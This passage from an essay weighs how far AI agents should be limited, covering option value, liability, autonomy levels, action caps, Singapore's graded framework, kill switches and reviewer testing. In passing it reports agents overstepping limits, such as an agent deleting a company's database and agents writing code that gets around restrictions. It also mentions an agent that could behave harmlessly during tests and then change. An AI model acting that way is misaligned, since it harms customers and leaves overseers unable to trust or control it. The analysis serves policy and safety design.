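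A small average loss can also conceal a risk that a company cannot absorb. A 0.1% chance of losing $500,000 is an average loss of $500, but the full loss would bankrupt a company with only $400,000. That company has good reason to pay more than $500 for a check that would prevent that loss.

### Losses that fall on other people

The people who decide whether to make a check may not be the ones who suffer if it is missing. When PocketOS lost its database, for example, the car-rental shops had to deal with customers whose bookings were missing. Suppose that a wrong deletion would cost the company $1,000 and its customers $499,000, and that a check has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one. The check is worth $250 to everyone together but only 50 cents to the company, so the company would skip it if it cost more than 50 cents.

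Regulation is important partly because competition can lead companies to neglect safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how this happened in the American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, where others bore much of the harm and customers could not easily tell which companies were safe. Governments can respond by making companies pay for the harm they cause, requiring and inspecting precautions, or requiring labels and certificates that help customers choose.

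Liability is attractive because it lets companies find the cheapest precaution, but it works only if the victim can hold someone responsible. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions people took. With agents, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user may know the intended use but not the weaknesses. If neither could have foreseen the mistake, the victim may have to bear the loss.

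Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the user primarily responsible but also holding developers and other suppliers to account, according to what each knew and could have prevented. This seems better than making the user solely responsible, because the user cannot correct a fault that only the developer can see.

### The value of waiting

A check also delays the action, and the delay can be valuable in itself. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of a natural area. If development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, the expected benefits of building now must exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to decide later. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, and showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

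Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old archive that costs $2,000 a month to store, and the company is planning for the next two months. There is a 10% chance that the company will need the archive, in which case deleting it would cost the company $30,000. A legal review at the end of the first month will show whether the company needs it.

| Choice | Average gain compared with keeping the archive |
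|---|---|
| Delete now | $4,000 − 0.1 × $30,000 = $1,000 |
| Wait for the review, then decide | 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800 |

Waiting is better by $800 than deleting the archive now, even though deleting it now looks profitable. The advantage comes entirely from the review. Without it, the company would only be paying for another month of storage and should delete the archive at once.

The main objection is that delay can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that thieves will copy the archive during the first month, at a cost of $200,000. That risk lowers the average value of waiting by $2,000, so waiting now leaves the company $200 worse off, while deleting at once still gains $1,000. Stolen records can't be made secret again, so the company has to compare two irreversible losses. Climate policy involves a similar comparison, because greenhouse gases can stay in the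 air for centuries and money spent on a power station is hard to get back.

This argument applies to rules as well as to single actions. A legislature that starts with strict limits on agents can loosen them once it knows more, but it can't reverse harm that has already happened. However, a hospital that goes without a useful agent for two years can't go back and treat the patients the agent would have helped. Option value therefore favours strict limits mainly where the possible harm is permanent and people will soon learn something useful, for example from a trial.

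### No fully autonomous agents

Of four common answers to how far limits should go, the strictest is that some agents should not be built. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which sets out five levels based on how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it selects tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

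Their best argument is that developers lose an important safeguard at the top level. As long as an agent can use only functions people have written, its developers can leave out dangerous ones or block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can get around such restrictions in ways nobody has thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues examined fourteen values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. More autonomy can also bring benefits, such as helping people finish more tasks, but they found no clear benefit from the last step to full autonomy. Their conclusion about risk is a reasoned judgement based on earlier research, product descriptions and news reports. They did not measure accidents at each level of autonomy.

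In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human control, but that control worked because people had a second source of information, which someone approving an agent's command often lacks.

A critic could reply that the ban would cover either too much or too little. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so a literal reading of the top level would prohibit products that many people use every day. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would allow a coding agent inside a sandbox with narrow credentials. On this reading, the ban would in effect require limits that an agent's own code cannot get around. That requirement is easier to defend and would have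 protected PocketOS.

The levels also describe who controls the program, not how much damage it can do. Knight Capital's order router wrote no code and contained no language model, but it cost the firm more than $460 million. A ban on fully autonomous agents would not reduce that kind of risk.

### Limits on how long an agent acts alone

A regulator could instead limit how many actions an agent takes on its own. Osogami (2025) proposes this in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, mainly to prevent human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes.

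Current rules often classify AI models by how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Osogami objects that much of an agent's ability to plan comes from computing it does while working on a task. Regulators could observe an agent's actions more easily than this computing, which is hard to measure because several copies can work in parallel and one agent can store results for another to use.

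He argues that people can recognise and rule out most harmful single actions, but cannot be sure about the combined effect of thousands or millions of them. In its simplest form, his rule would let agents take *T* actions in a row once people know that runs of up to *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk. The limit would rise as evidence accumulated.

A harness can easily enforce a cap of this kind, and many organisations already stop their agents after a set number of steps. The cap also limits how far an early mistake can spread. But it is a poor general measure of danger. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a single request, while another agent might read 10,000 files without changing anything. The cap would also miss actions that an agent bundles into a script, and a user could get around it by starting a new run whenever the old one reached its limit.

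The evidence would also be slow to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends in disaster takes about three million independent runs without a disaster. A safe record at one run length is good evidence about accidental mistakes, but it might prove little about the worst risks, such as deliberate deception. Osogami himself warns that an agent could behave harmlessly during tests, or until a certain date, and then change.

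A better rule might consider both how many actions an agent takes and what their consequences are. The agent could read files for hours but would have to stop after, say, five payments, and before any deletion that nobody has shown to be reversible.

### Graded limits and accountability in Singapore

Singapore's government recommends limits that depend on the agent's job. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced a framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

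The current version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) recommends that organisations weigh the likelihood and impact of failure against the agent's benefits. Autonomy and complicated tasks raise the likelihood, while access to sensitive data and irreversible actions raise the impact. The framework also recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and preferring limits built into the software to instructions that the model may not follow.

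Graded limits focus people's attention where a mistake would do the most harm, which is also where the calculation shows that checks are most worthwhile. For example, Dayos, a company that automates office work, uses an agent for its own IT requests. The company sorted the types of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

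| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Act once the person who made the request confirms; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

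Labels can easily be wrong, as the first row shows. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. It can change a password again, but if an impostor requests the reset, the impostor also confirms it and may read confidential files long before the next review. Unless Dayos has identity checks that the framework does not describe, some of these requests belong in a stricter group.

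In a second example, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent works with reference codes and never receives employees' bank details, so it cannot miscopy an account number, although it could presumably still confuse two employees. A person makes one decision each month instead of approving every payment separately.

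The framework also recommends that organisations check whether their reviewers are paying attention by recording how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long their reviews take. A low rejection rate does not prove rubber-stamping, so an organisation could also test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that its software would never carry out.

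The weakness of this approach is that it leaves most of the judgement to the organisation, which decides how much remaining risk is tolerable even though customers or strangers may bear part of it. The framework's case studies describe the controls that companies adopted, but not how often those controls failed. Legal accountability gives a company a reason to assess its risks honestly, but only if victims can find out what happened and prove it.

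Making the grades legally binding raises the question of who assigns them. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's grade depends partly on its intended use, which is hard to pin down for a general-purpose agent. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested that people could use the system for high-risk purposes. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures or specify them for the organisations that use the system, but does not clearly require those organisations to put the measures into practice.

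### Existing law and ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think that society can control AI much as it has controlled earlier technologies. They argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person approves actions without properly reviewing them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as monitoring, narrow credentials, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. They expect companies to adopt many of these for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In their view, regulation should fill the gaps, preferably with rules for each sector. This approach doesn't require waiting for a new law on agents, and ordinary controls would have prevented the PocketOS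 deletion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, warns against restrictions that governments impose before harm has occurred, that burden people who did not cause it, or that bypass normal lawmaking. It recommends investing in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The essay deals mainly with deliberate misuse, but resilience measures such as off-site backups also limit the damage from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have so far done too little to build resilience.

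Their evidence on market forces is mixed. They observe that self-driving companies with better safety practices have also done better commercially, citing Waymo and Cruise as examples. But they say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, and most software agents don't need a licence that could be revoked.

Critics also question the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first and AI could still differ fundamentally from those technologies. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the argument based on this comparison gives no reason to oppose laws against harms that AI already causes. That point is fair, and some agents already cause harm by deleting data or misdirecting payments.

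Gardhouse and colleagues question two common engineering tools, automatic kill switches and rollbacks. Someone has to specify a kill switch's trigger in advance, but an agent in a new situation may do something nobody expected. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may not be one after an irreversible action.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the offices of the Wall Street Journal as an experiment. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Writing a trigger for each of those mistakes beforehand would have been hard.

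But a trigger can work without describing the mistake. A rule that stopped all orders once the machine had lost $200 would have worked whether the money went on fish or a games console, although it would not have recovered anything the agent had already given away. A person who notices the problem in time can also stop an agent without a predefined trigger. The objection is therefore strongest where harm does not quickly show up in a number, as when an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person. Neither a loss limit nor a rollback helps in that case, so the file needs to be checked before the agent sends it.
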